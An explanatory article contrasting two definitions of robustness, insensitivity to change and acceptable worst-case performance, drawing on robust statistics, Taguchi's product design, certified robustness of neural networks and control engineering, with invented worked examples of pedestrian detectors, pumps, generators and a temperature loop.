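# Two definitions of robustness in machine learning and systems engineering: insensitivity and acceptable worst-case performance

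## What a claim of robustness has to specify

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change or differ from what its makers assumed. Engineers want it in power grids, vehicles and radio links. Machine-learning researchers want it in models that have to cope with noisy images, reworded instructions and deliberate attacks. The word's meaning varies somewhat between fields. In *Robust design as a team sport*, Goetz, Campean and colleagues (2025) report that product designers want behaviour that is insensitive to disturbances, AI developers want algorithms that malicious input and extreme cases do not affect, and production engineers want high performance despite disturbances.

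Most of this usage has one of two senses. The first is insensitivity, meaning that a system's output or performance changes little when conditions change. The second is acceptable worst-case performance, which requires a system to perform at a required level in every condition considered. Systems engineers often widen the second sense into a mission-level view, in which a design is robust when the whole system, including its operators and fallbacks, avoids unacceptable performance across its operating context. The operating context is all the conditions in which people will use the system, including adversaries and other systems. *A Decision-based Perspective on Assessing System Robustness* (Malak, Baxter and Hsiao, 2015) comes close to this view, calling a system robust if it avoids the downside consequences of uncertainty.

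A single reference work can define robustness in more than one way. *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), lists one definition that requires a system to withstand external demands "without degradation or loss of functionality", and another that requires it to function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A pump that slows by a fifth in the cold but still delivers enough water meets the second definition but not the first.

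### The five parts of a claim

*Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that a claim of robustness must specify: a system (with a model of it, if the study uses one), a measure of performance, a set of perturbations and a measure of insensitivity. A perturbation is a specified change to an input, a parameter or the environment. The paper uses the question "Are bacteria robust?" to show why these specifications are needed. Nobody can answer it without knowing which species is meant and in what environment; whether the property of interest is movement, growth or reproduction; whether the changes are in temperature, pressure or nutrients; and how to measure the effect.

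Other papers list different parts. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires the thing being assessed, the behaviour with its acceptance criterion, and the condition. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), who write about water supply and flood protection, ask for the options being compared, a performance metric and a set of future scenarios. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and add a baseline and a tolerable deviation from it. Merging these lists gives five parts: the system, the measure of performance, the conditions, the reference point, and the tolerated change or threshold.

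The choice of system matters because a trained model is usually one of several components. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* distinguishes the model from the "AI-enabled system", the software that contains it, and allows separate claims about each. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Goetz and colleagues say that research on vehicles with embedded AI has concentrated on making the AI module insensitive to unforeseen sensor input, and that it lacks a systematic treatment of the whole system over its life.

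The measure of performance determines which errors count. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects videos for children with a detector of shoplifters. For the filter they put precision first, meaning that nearly everything it lets through should be harmless, even if it also rejects some acceptable videos. For the detector, a shop may prefer recall, catching most thieves and accepting some false alerts. A badly chosen measure can make a claim of robustness meaningless. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame misses nobody in any weather, so by miss rate alone it is perfectly insensitive to weather and meets any worst-case threshold.

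No single list of conditions fits every system. Tamponi and colleagues note that resistance to adversarial attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) finds that a safety case has to define the circumstances explicitly, along with the level of robustness that suffices, even though the international standard it quotes defines robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) offers a practical format, which attaches to each performance requirement a bounded operating context in which it must hold, such as one without camera degradation. Together, these contexts should cover everything the system is meant to face.

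The reference point is usually the nominal condition, the one a system's makers designed or trained it for. Tamponi and colleagues assume this when they start from a fully trained and tested system with known performance under standard conditions. But Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Robustness* that a change of conditions can make the task itself harder, so that even a theoretically optimal system would do worse. A car, for example, takes longer to reach a more distant destination even if nothing is wrong with it. They therefore treat robustness as relative to a system's alternatives, so the reference point may be another design rather than another condition. Claims of acceptable worst-case performance can often do without a reference point, since a fixed limit on errors doesn't depend on how well the system performed under nominal conditions.

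The last part of the claim is the criterion for passing, which is a tolerated change for insensitivity and a threshold for acceptable worst-case performance. Tamponi and colleagues expect less tolerance where the stakes are higher, as in clinical decisions. A tolerance may also need two numbers: the size of drop allowed and the share of cases in which a larger drop is permissible. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly calls a robustness claim "semantically incomplete" if it leaves out the distribution of tasks or the family of perturbations, but its theorem about guarantees illustrates why a claim should state the two numbers separately. According to the theorem, a guarantee fails as soon as one permitted perturbation causes an excessive drop on any non-zero share of tasks. The proof works only for guarantees that permit no exceptions. A guarantee that lets 5% of tasks fail still holds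 if a perturbation causes an excessive drop on 1% of them.

### Notation

Write h(x, ξ) for the loss of design x in condition ξ. Loss is a number that measures how badly a system performs, so lower is better. Write ξ0 for the nominal condition, Ξ for the uncertainty set (the set of conditions the claim covers) and t for the threshold, the highest loss that is still acceptable. The two senses then read:

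- Insensitivity: the difference between h(x, ξ) and h(x, ξ0) is small for every ξ in Ξ.
- Acceptable worst-case performance: h(x, ξ) ≤ t for every ξ in Ξ.

The notation comes from *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on wireless sensing and communication, with one difference. In the tutorial, ξ0 is the true condition, which a designer may not know, and ξ̂ is the value the designer assumes. In one of its examples, x is a radar's transmit power, ξ is the radar's location, and h is the error in the position it reports for a target. Under the tutorial's definition, a system must satisfy both requirements to count as robust. Whether either requirement implies the other is a separate mathematical question.

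### An invented example: three pedestrian detectors

Suppose a carmaker must choose among three pedestrian detectors, A, B and C. The loss is the miss rate, the percentage of pedestrians a detector fails to report. Clear weather is the nominal condition, the uncertainty set has five members, and the threshold is 10%. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Share of time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
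| Clear weather | 70% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Rain | 15% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Night | 10% | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Glare | 4% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Fog | 1% | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | | 0 points | 6 points | 19 points |
| Worst miss rate | | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| Average, weighted by share of time | | 12% | 2.82% | 1.23% |

A ranks first on insensitivity because its miss rate does not change, although it misses about one pedestrian in eight even in perfect visibility. B ranks first on worst-case performance, with a miss rate of 8% in fog, and is the only one of the three that stays under the threshold in all conditions. C ranks first on average performance because fog is so rare that a 20% miss rate there adds only 0.2 points to its overall miss rate.

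Average performance fits neither definition, but McPhail and colleagues list expected performance across scenarios among the metrics that analysts use for robustness, along with variance, regret and satisficing (seeking a design that meets a threshold rather than the best possible one). They describe earlier comparisons in which the choice of metric changed which option ranked first. A team that calls C the most robust detector because of its average is therefore using the word acceptably by that field's standards, but the team also needs to name the metric, because that is what a buyer most needs to know.

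Small changes to the other parts of the claim also change the results. If fog is removed from the uncertainty set, C's worst miss rate falls to 2%, compared with 6% for B, while A's range stays at zero. With fog included, A passes along with B if the threshold is raised to 12%, and none passes if it is lowered to 7%.

The choice of reference point has a similar effect. If B's makers had trained it mainly for night driving, its largest departure from the nominal miss rate would be 3 points instead of 6, with every entry in the table unchanged. If the reference is instead the best detector available in each condition, the relevant quantity is regret, which is how much worse a design does than that detector. The largest regret is 11 points for A, 4 for B and 12 for C, so C ranks last even though it has the lowest miss rate in four of the five conditions.

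Malak and colleagues observe that earlier attempts to quantify robustness relied on the standard deviation of a system's responses, or on the expected ratio of performance under perturbation to nominal performance. A report that gives only a ratio has to specify which performance measure it uses, because the same change can look large in one measure and small in another. Between clear weather and fog, B's miss rate quadruples, from 2% to 8%. Its detection rate, which is the same information, falls from 98% to 92%, a loss of about 6% of its clear-weather value.

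All these comparisons concern only the detector. A claim about the car's robustness would need other losses, such as collisions, and could include how the car responds to fog.

### Reliability, resilience and adaptivity

Robustness is one of several terms for how a design copes with uncertainty. *Comparison of ilities for protection against uncertainty in system design* (Chalupnik, Wynn and Clarkson, 2013) compares six of them, including robustness, as ways to reduce the impact of uncertainties without removing their sources. Reliability, resilience and adaptivity come up often enough to need distinguishing from robustness.

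Reliability concerns how often a system does what it should. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts an international definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Engineers commonly express it as a probability. Schwarze and colleagues describe the usual procedure as fixing a criterion for acceptable performance, drawing a condition at random and asking how likely the system is to meet the criterion. In their usage, measures of robustness also include information about how much performance changes. With the 10% limit as the criterion, the probability is 0 for detector A, 1 for B and 0.99 for C. A has zero reliability despite being perfectly insensitive, and C is highly reliable even though its worst-case performance is unacceptable.

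Resilience, in its narrower meaning, is recovery after a failure or a loss of performance. h(x, ξ) cannot express it, because it gives the loss in a condition but not how long the loss lasts. Schwarze and colleagues repeat an example from research on power grids, where a grid is robust if blackouts are rare and resilient if they are short. They warn that someone who checks the grid only at eight each morning and almost never finds a blackout may conclude that it is robust, even if it fails many times a day and recovers within seconds. They also use an example from plant biology to show that either property can occur without the other. A plant that grows under many steady levels of light but cannot tolerate switching between them is robust but not resilient. A plant that makes up for dark spells with fast growth in the sun, but dies in permanent shade, is resilient but not robust.

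*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) treats reliability as binary, either success or failure, and resilience as a scale from degraded operation through partial recovery to full function. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (2025) stresses that the two differ in aim. Designers who aim for resilience assume that unforeseen events will happen, so they do not try to prevent every failure.

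Publications distinguish robustness from resilience in different ways. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, recommend a broad meaning of resilience that covers both maintaining and restoring service, with robustness as one of its dimensions. SEBoK likewise lists robustness as a basic attribute of resilience. Other works differ on whether handling software faults counts as resilience or robustness. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) reserves robustness for noisy or adversarial data and assigns recovery from hardware failures and software bugs to resilience. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a measure called "fault robustness", which covers timeouts and malformed responses from the tools an AI agent calls, and under which a robust agent should retry or fall back on something else.

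Adaptivity means changing the design as conditions change. Wang, Dai and colleagues contrast it with robustness using the example of a driver in fog. An adaptive driver gauges how thick the fog is and adjusts the fog lights to match, while a robust driver keeps to a low speed however thick it gets. The adaptive strategy needs current information and the means to act on it. If either is lacking, the remaining option is a fixed design that tolerates the uncertainty.

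Jensen and colleagues reject the contrast and treat adaptation as one route to robustness, alongside invariance (the vehicle drives the same way in all conditions) and responsiveness (it slows down on a snow-covered road, following a rule that stays the same from trip to trip). An adaptive vehicle, in their terms, learns from experience how wind-blown dust affects braking and behaves differently the next time. Much of the disagreement depends on what x stands for. A car that slows in snow has changed its design if x is a speed, but if x is the rule "slow down when the road is covered", only the design's output has changed. Learning from the dust changes the rule, so earlier test results describe a different x, unless the claim specifies the learning procedure itself as the design.

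## Robustness as insensitivity to change

Statisticians first used the word "robust" to describe methods whose conclusions were insensitive to small errors in their assumptions. Product engineers later sought a similar insensitivity in manufactured goods, and many machine-learning researchers now seek it in a model's predictions.

### Box, Huber and the assumptions behind a test

Stigler (2010) dates the statistical use of the word "robustness" to a 1953 article by George Box. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Box (1981) traced the article to his summer job in 1947 at a laboratory that flexed samples of rubber and plastic until they broke. The usual methods for comparing materials assumed that measurement errors were independent and followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). But a sample breaks at its weakest point, so Box doubted that breaking strengths were normally distributed, and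 plots of past data supported his doubt.

The 1953 article found that tests comparing the averages of several groups still worked reasonably well when the errors were not normal, and Box called these tests robust. Tests comparing the groups' variances, meaning how widely the values spread, were extremely sensitive to non-normality. Box also criticized the practice of running a variance test first to check whether a comparison of averages was safe. He likened it to putting to sea in a rowing boat to find out whether an ocean liner could leave port, because the variance test was far more sensitive to non-normality than the comparison of averages.

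In *Robust Statistics*, Huber and Ronchetti (2009) define robustness as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions". They argue that it matters because analysts use statistical assumptions that nobody expects to be exactly true, trusting that a minor error in the model will cause only a minor error in the conclusions. This trust is sometimes misplaced, as they illustrate with an example that John Tukey published in 1960.

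In Tukey's example, most measurements have normal errors, but a small share have errors three times as large. An analyst can estimate the scatter of the measurements with either the root mean square deviation or the mean absolute deviation. On purely normal data, the root mean square deviation reaches the same precision with about 12% fewer measurements. That advantage disappears if two measurements in a thousand have the larger errors. If 5% do, the mean absolute deviation needs only half as many measurements as the root mean square deviation. Huber and Ronchetti add that good data in the physical sciences typically look like a mixture with between 1% and 10% of the larger errors, so the root mean square deviation is usually the worse choice even for good data.

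### Changing one value in a sample of five

Suppose a laboratory records five breaking strengths: 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 10. If a clerk misplaces a decimal point and enters 12 as 120, the mean rises to 31.6 but the median is still 10. More generally, if any value z replaces the 12, the mean changes by (z − 12)/5, which can be arbitrarily large, while the median stays within the range 9 to 10.

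The influence function generalises this comparison. Let F be the distribution of the good data and T the estimator, for example the mean or the median. Now mix in a small share ε of observations that all equal z, and write δz for the distribution that puts everything at z. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate starts to move:

IF(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδz) − T(F)] / ε

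The influence of an observation z on the mean equals z minus the true mean, so a more extreme value always has more influence. For the median of normal data with standard deviation σ, the influence is 1.25σ for any z above the centre and −1.25σ for any z below it. An observation a thousand standard deviations above the centre therefore moves the median no more than one just above the centre.

An estimator's gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of its influence function. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, compares this sensitivity to a bound on a derivative. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25σ for the median. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that when the sensitivity is finite, the bias from contamination stays approximately bounded as long as the data are close to the assumed distribution.

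The influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small contamination, so it is only an approximation when more of the data is bad. Loh's formula for the median's largest possible bias can be used to check how accurate that approximation is. With 10% bad data, the influence function predicts a shift of at most 0.13 standard deviations, and the true maximum is 0.14. With 25% the figures are 0.31 and 0.43, and with 40% they are 0.50 and 0.97. This fits a rule of thumb that Loh reproduces from a standard textbook, which says the approximation is reliable up to about a quarter of the estimator's breakdown point and still usable up to half.

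The breakdown point is the largest share of the data that can be replaced with arbitrary values while the estimate stays bounded. It is zero for the mean, because changing a single value can move the mean arbitrarily far. For the median of five values it is two fifths, and in large samples it approaches one half. Loh repeats Huber's analogy with a bridge, in which the influence function measures the effect of a tiny disturbance and the breakdown point measures how big a disturbance has to be before the bridge collapses.

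The breakdown point is already a worst-case measure, because it covers every possible replacement, including one that an adversary might choose. Huber's theory also addressed the worst case. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Robust statistics*, he looked for the estimator whose largest variance, over all mixtures with a given share of bad data, was as small as possible. The statistical tradition therefore covered large changes and worst cases as well as small changes and typical ones, but its aim was always to keep the estimate stable.

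Huber came to regard the pursuit of the highest possible breakdown point as misguided because it was too pessimistic and neglected stability. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, also find the classical measure very pessimistic. They instead ask how many observations somebody would have to change to move the result by a given amount. For the median of the five strengths, one change can move it by 1, two can move it by 2, and three can move it by any amount. A single change can move the mean by any amount. For a statistical test, the same calculation gives the number of observations that would have to change to reverse the conclusion.

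These figures are for one dataset, and a general claim about the estimator would have to cover others too. For example, the values 0, 0, 10, 20 and 20 also have a median of 10, but replacing one of the 20s with a 0 lowers the median to 0. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) accordingly treats the largest effect of replacing one point in a fixed dataset as a local version of worst-case stability.

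Insensitivity reduces precision when the assumptions are right. On exactly normal data, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean for the same precision. Statisticians therefore look for compromises, for example by finding the most efficient estimator whose influence function stays below a chosen limit. Huber's estimator penalises small deviations by their square, as the mean does, but the penalty grows only linearly for large ones. If the change from square to linear comes at 1.5 units, Huber's estimate for the five strengths is 10 whether the last entry is 12 or 120. With a common choice of changeover point, the estimator keeps about 95% of the mean's efficiency on normal data.

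### Taguchi's product design

Genichi Taguchi brought the same idea to manufacturing. According to Göhler's *Metric-driven Robust Design* (2017), he worked in the 1950s at the laboratory of Japan's telephone company, which had to cope with poor raw materials and equipment after the war. He looked for designs that would be less sensitive to variation instead of trying to remove it. American companies including AT&T, Ford and Xerox adopted the approach in the 1980s.

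Taguchi's method separates the influences on a product into control factors and noise factors. The designer can set control factors, such as a dimension or a material. Noise factors are differences between units, the load and temperature in use, and wear, which the designer can't set or can't set cheaply. The designer runs experiments that vary both kinds of factor and looks for control settings at which the noise has little effect. This often works because the response is curved, so a change of 1° may alter the output a lot at one setting and hardly at all at another.

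The method also changes what counts as a defect. Traditional quality control sets limits and passes everything inside them. If a pump should deliver 100 ml a minute and the limits are 90 and 110, a unit that delivers 109.9 passes and one that delivers 110.1 fails, although no customer could tell them apart. Taguchi instead assigns a loss to every departure from the target:

L = k(y − m)²

Here y is the output, m is the target, and k converts squared deviations into money. To set k, the designer estimates the deviation at which the product would fail in half of its applications and the cost of such a failure. If a deviation of 20 ml costs $8, then k is 8/400, or $0.02 per ml².

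The average of this loss splits into two parts. Let μ be the mean output under noise and σ² its variance. Then y − m is the sum of (y − μ) and (μ − m), and when both are squared and averaged the cross term vanishes, which leaves

average loss = k[σ² + (μ − m)²]

The first part, the variance, measures sensitivity to noise. The second part, the squared bias, is the penalty for being off target on average. The two usually need different remedies, and Taguchi tells designers to reduce the variance first and then correct the mean. Conventional practice did the reverse, which in Taguchi's view led to expensive trial and error.

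Taguchi uses a signal-to-noise ratio, a measure borrowed from communications engineering, to choose between designs before correcting the mean. For a product with a target value, the ratio in decibels is 10 log₁₀(μ²/σ²), where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A higher ratio means less spread relative to the mean.

In an invented example, two pumps with different valves have a target flow of 100 ml a minute. The noise factor is the temperature of the liquid, which is cold, normal or hot equally often. The losses omit the factor k.

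| Pump | Cold | Normal | Hot | Mean | Variance | Squared bias | Average loss | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 21.8 dB |
| Q | 76 | 80 | 84 | 80 | 10.7 | 400 | 410.7 | 27.8 dB |
| Q, motor 25% faster | 95 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 27.8 dB |

A designer who compares average losses at the start picks P, because Q delivers too little. A faster motor is enough to correct this, and it cuts Q's average loss to $0.33 per pump, compared with $1.33 for P. Q has the better signal-to-noise ratio from the start, and the faster motor doesn't change that ratio. A buyer with limits of 90 and 110 would accept both P and the faster Q, and would have no reason to prefer either.

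Statisticians welcomed Taguchi's aim but disputed his choice of ratio. *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* describes his ratios as combining the mean and the standard deviation in one measure. A rise of 6 dB can come from halving the spread or from doubling the mean, and engineers can't tell which from the ratio alone. NIST advises in its teaching slides on Taguchi's designs that analysing the mean and the standard deviation is often more informative. Goetz and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Box on the limits of Taguchi's experimental approach, and report that many engineers now work from fitted models and simulations instead.

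*Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment* (1987) raises the question of why Taguchi maximises the signal-to-noise ratio, μ²/σ², when his stated objective is the smallest average quadratic loss. One answer is that, if the designer can multiply every output by the same factor, scaling the mean μ to the target m changes the variance from σ² to m²σ²/μ². This variance is the only remaining loss, so the design with the highest ratio also has the lowest loss after correction. Göhler gives two other advantages of the ratio. Its logarithm turns multiplicative effects into additive ones, which are easier to analyse, and its link to the loss lets a company put a price on an improvement.

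The defence depends on how the correction works. A third pump, R, delivers 134, 140 and 146 ml, and its ratio of 29.1 dB is the highest of the three. If a slower motor scales R's output down to the target, its loss is 12.2, which is lower than Q's, as expected from the ratios. If the only available correction is a bypass that adds or removes a fixed flow, the spread doesn't change. R then has a loss of 24 and Q a loss of 10.7, so choosing the pump with the highest ratio would be a mistake. Looking at the mean and the variance separately avoids this mistake, so the critics' advice is the safer default. The ratio is a useful shortcut for an engineer who knows that the spread grows in proportion to the mean.

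### Unchanged predictions in machine learning

A trained model also has noise factors, such as blur, a different camera or a typing error. A worse problem is that people can design the noise. An attacker can change an image of a harmless mole so slightly that no doctor would notice, and a model may then classify the mole as malignant with high confidence. Researchers who define robustness as insensitivity want the prediction to stay the same under every perturbation up to a certain size. Some train models for this, with methods that include adversarial training on the most damaging perturbations they can find. Others try to prove that a finished model has this property.

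Many of the proofs use a Lipschitz bound, which caps the change in output per unit of change in input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs u and v,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L × distance(u, v)

Loh's comparison of gross-error sensitivity with a bounded derivative describes the same kind of limit, applied there to a distribution instead of an image.

Suppose a detector gives each image a score from 0 to 1, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. An image that scores 0.9 is 0.4 above the cut-off, so any perturbation that changes the report must move the image a distance of at least 0.4/0.2 = 2. That distance is the image's certified radius. An image that scores 0.55 has a radius of only 0.25. If a model chooses among several classes, and each class's score has Lipschitz constant L, the radius is the gap between the top two scores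 divided by 2L, because the top score can fall while the second rises.

The changes covered by a radius of 2 depend on how the researchers measure distance. A common choice is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes in pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 2 allows a change of about 0.005 in every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in three of them. Fog changes most of the image by much more than 0.005 per value. The certificate therefore gives a strong guarantee about small changes, which is more useful against an attacker whose changes must be invisible than against weather.

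The constant is hard to determine precisely for a large network. Multiplying the upper bounds for each layer gives an upper bound for the whole network, so ten layers with a bound of 2 each give an overall bound of 1,024, even if the network never comes near it. When the bound is this loose, the certified radii are too small to be useful. Engineers can train networks to keep each layer's constant low, but this makes the networks somewhat less flexible.

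Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer has probability p of more than one half, the smoothed prediction can't change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) around the image, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. In practice p is estimated from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

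Neither kind of certificate guarantees that the model's prediction is correct. A model that confidently misses a pedestrian in an image can still have a large certified radius around that image. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

### Freiesleben and Grote's general definition

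The philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote have tried to state what all these uses have in common. On their account, robustness relates two things: a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which might change. The target is robust to the modifier if relevant interventions on the modifier don't change the target by more than a set tolerance. The interventions that count make up the modifier's domain. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance:

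distance(T, T after setting M to v) ≤ α, for every v in D

One example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The target is the model's performance in use, the modifier is the distribution of images it receives, and the domain might be images from other makes of X-ray machine. The target can also be a single prediction, or the explanation a separate method gives for that prediction. The modifier can be any earlier stage of building or using the model, such as the training data or a setting of the training algorithm.

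Of the three invented pedestrian detectors, only A, whose miss rate stays at 12%, counts as robust under this definition when the weather is the modifier and the tolerance is 5 points. Freiesleben and Grote hold that analyzing robustness is meaningful only once a model performs well enough on data like its training data, and A would hardly qualify. But this condition is not part of the definition, and somebody has to decide what "well enough" means.

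Their formula measures distance, so it treats improvement and deterioration alike. If a better camera cut B's miss rate from 8% to 1% in fog, the 7-point change would exceed a tolerance of 5 points. This symmetry makes sense for predictions, where any different answer counts as a change, but most users would want a measure of performance to count only losses.

The word "intervention" makes the account causal, because it concerns what would happen to the target if somebody changed the modifier. Freiesleben and Grote concede that a trained model, considered purely as a mathematical function, may not need a causal description, but they argue that such a description does no harm there and is necessary wherever real causes connect the modifier to the target. For example, patients who distrust algorithms may avoid a hospital that uses one, so the model's predictions change the data it later receives.

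Freiesleben and Grote also argue that robustness can't be reduced to better-known ideas. Ordinary generalisation means low error on new data from the same source, whereas robustness concerns a change of source. Extrapolation means prediction beyond the range of the training data while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, but robustness also has to cover cases where that relation changes. For example, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clearer signs of COVID-19 in 2020 than in late 2022. Estimates of uncertainty weight each condition by its probability, so an unlikely disaster may barely affect them. In Freiesleben and Grote's definition, every condition in the domain counts equally, and a single excessive change refutes a claim of robustness. Their version of insensitivity therefore contains a worst case, as the breakdown point does, but it concerns the largest change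 rather than the worst performance.

### Why its holders prefer this sense

Designers can rank designs by insensitivity before anyone has agreed on a threshold. This is useful when someone writing a statistical method doesn't know how much error each future user can accept, or when a company that sells one component to twenty manufacturers faces twenty different limits. Designers can still use gross-error sensitivity to distinguish the median from the mean, and variance to distinguish pump Q from pump P once both are on target. A pass-or-fail claim needs a tolerance, but that tolerance is defined relative to the system's own behaviour under nominal conditions, which its makers can measure. They can often set it without settling what society should accept.

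Insensitivity is also cheaper to test, because checking whether predictions change often requires no labels (records of the correct answers). An engineer can take 1,000 unlabelled street images, darken each one slightly, and count how many predictions change. Labels cost money, and once a product is in use they may arrive late or never. Technical standards for neural networks include stability checks of this kind.

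Such a test measures the stability of predictions, which differs from the stability of performance. Suppose a detector that answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" makes 50 errors on the original 1,000 images and 50 errors on the darkened ones, but on different images. Its error rate is 5% both times, yet 100 of its answers have changed. The label-free test detects these changes, which a comparison of error rates would miss. The test assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. If the perturbation removes the pedestrian from the picture, a model that still answers "pedestrian" is wrong.

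Insensitivity is useful to engineers mainly because it makes a system predictable. If a small change in conditions can cause only a small change in behaviour, test results carry over to nearby conditions that nobody tested. When components are connected in series, their Lipschitz constants also multiply to give a bound for the whole system. Suppose image-processing software with a Lipschitz constant of 2 feeds the detector whose score has a constant of 0.2. The pair has a constant of at most 0.4, so the image that scored 0.9 still has a certified radius of at least 1 against changes to the raw camera signal. Engineers can calculate this before connecting the two parts.

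Göhler points out that a design with low sensitivity also lets manufacturers work to wider tolerances without losing quality. If a pump's flow changes by 30 ml for each millimetre of error in a valve, keeping the flow within 3 ml requires valves accurate to 0.1 mm. If the flow changes by only 10 ml per millimetre, valves accurate to 0.3 mm are enough.

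## Robustness as acceptable performance in the worst case

Under the worst-case definition, a product is robust if its performance meets the buyer's needs in every condition the robustness claim covers. A pump that delivers less water than the buyer needs is not robust in this sense, even if its flow never varies.

The main argument for this definition is that poor performance harms users even when it is no worse than usual. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, the pedestrian is no better off because the car would have missed them in sunshine too. A detector that is excellent in clear weather and adequate in fog has a large performance drop, but it gives nobody reason to complain.

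A worst-case guarantee also doesn't require knowing how often each condition occurs. A carmaker entering a new country may not know how often its cars will meet fog there, and an attacker can make a rare condition common by choosing it. Because the guarantee holds regardless of these frequencies, other engineers can use it in their designs. If a detector reports every pedestrian within half a second in all the covered conditions, brake designers can allow half a second for detection in any of them.

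### Minimax and the threshold

A worst-case analysis can either look for the best available design or check whether a given design is good enough:

- Minimax: choose the x whose largest loss h(x, ξ) over the set Ξ is smallest.
- Threshold: accept x if its largest loss h(x, ξ) over the set Ξ is at most t.

Suppose a hospital needs a backup generator that restores power within 10 seconds. The three models on offer have these invented starting times, in seconds:

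| Generator | Cold | Mild | Hot | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 14 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| H | 12 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| J | 20 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

H is the minimax choice, but it misses the requirement by two seconds. No other model has a shorter worst time, so all three fail. The hospital could look for a fourth model, or put the generator in a heated room, which would remove cold from the uncertainty set. The worst times would then be 8 seconds for G, 11 for H and 5 for J. J would become the minimax choice, and G would also pass, but H would still fail. The threshold doesn't rank G and J, so the hospital could buy the cheaper one.

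The two forms are closely connected because the minimax design passes the threshold whenever any design does. Wang and colleagues therefore state that minimax optimisation finds robust designs only if the threshold is no lower than the minimax design's worst loss. An engineer with only a pass-or-fail test can also find the minimax design by tightening the threshold until one design is left. With the cold included, all three generators pass at 20 seconds, G and H pass at 14, and only H passes at 12.

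Minimax is useful when nobody has agreed on a threshold, or when every reduction in the worst loss is worth having. But it always selects the candidate with the smallest worst-case loss, even if all the candidates are dangerous. A claim that worst-case performance is acceptable therefore needs a threshold, and minimax is one way to look for a design that meets it.

### Control engineering: stability and performance

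Control engineers work with feedback loops. A controller measures the output of a device, which they call the plant, and adjusts the device's input. They design the controller using a model of the plant that never matches the real one exactly. Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, a set of university lecture slides, begins by calling a control system robust if it is insensitive to this mismatch. The tests that Schuster then teaches are worst-case tests over a set of possible plants:

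- Robust stability: the loop is stable with every plant in the set, so disturbances die out instead of growing.
- Robust performance: the loop is stable and also meets its performance specification with every plant in the set.

IEEE's overview *Robustness* likewise requires a robust loop to preserve both stability and a defined level of performance under specified kinds of uncertainty.

A simple loop is enough to show the difference. Once a minute, a controller measures how far the water in a tank is from the desired temperature, and it heats or cools the water in proportion to that error. Let K be the correction it applies per degree of error, and g the number of degrees the water changes per unit of correction. An error of e degrees then becomes

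new error = e − gKe = (1 − gK)e

The nominal value of g is 1, but the real value may be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. The loop is stable if the multiplier 1 − gK lies between −1 and 1. The specification also requires the error to shrink by at least half every minute, so the multiplier must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Controller | g = 0.4 | g = 1 | g = 1.6 | Stable for every g? | Halves the error for every g? |
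|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| K = 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | Yes | No |
| K = 1.3 | 0.48 | −0.3 | −1.08 | No | No |

All three controllers meet the specification at the nominal value. But with K = 1.3 and g = 1.6, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, so an error of 10 degrees grows to about 22 within ten minutes. The other two controllers are robustly stable but too slow for some values of g.

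K = 1 is the minimax choice, with a worst multiplier of magnitude 0.6. Raising K would worsen the overshoot at g = 1.6, and lowering K would slow the correction at g = 0.4, so no fixed K can meet the specification over this range. If better measurements narrow the range of g to 0.5–1.5, K = 1 just passes. In general, the smallest possible worst multiplier in this loop is (gmax − gmin)/(gmax + gmin), which Schuster also uses to express the relative uncertainty of a parameter.

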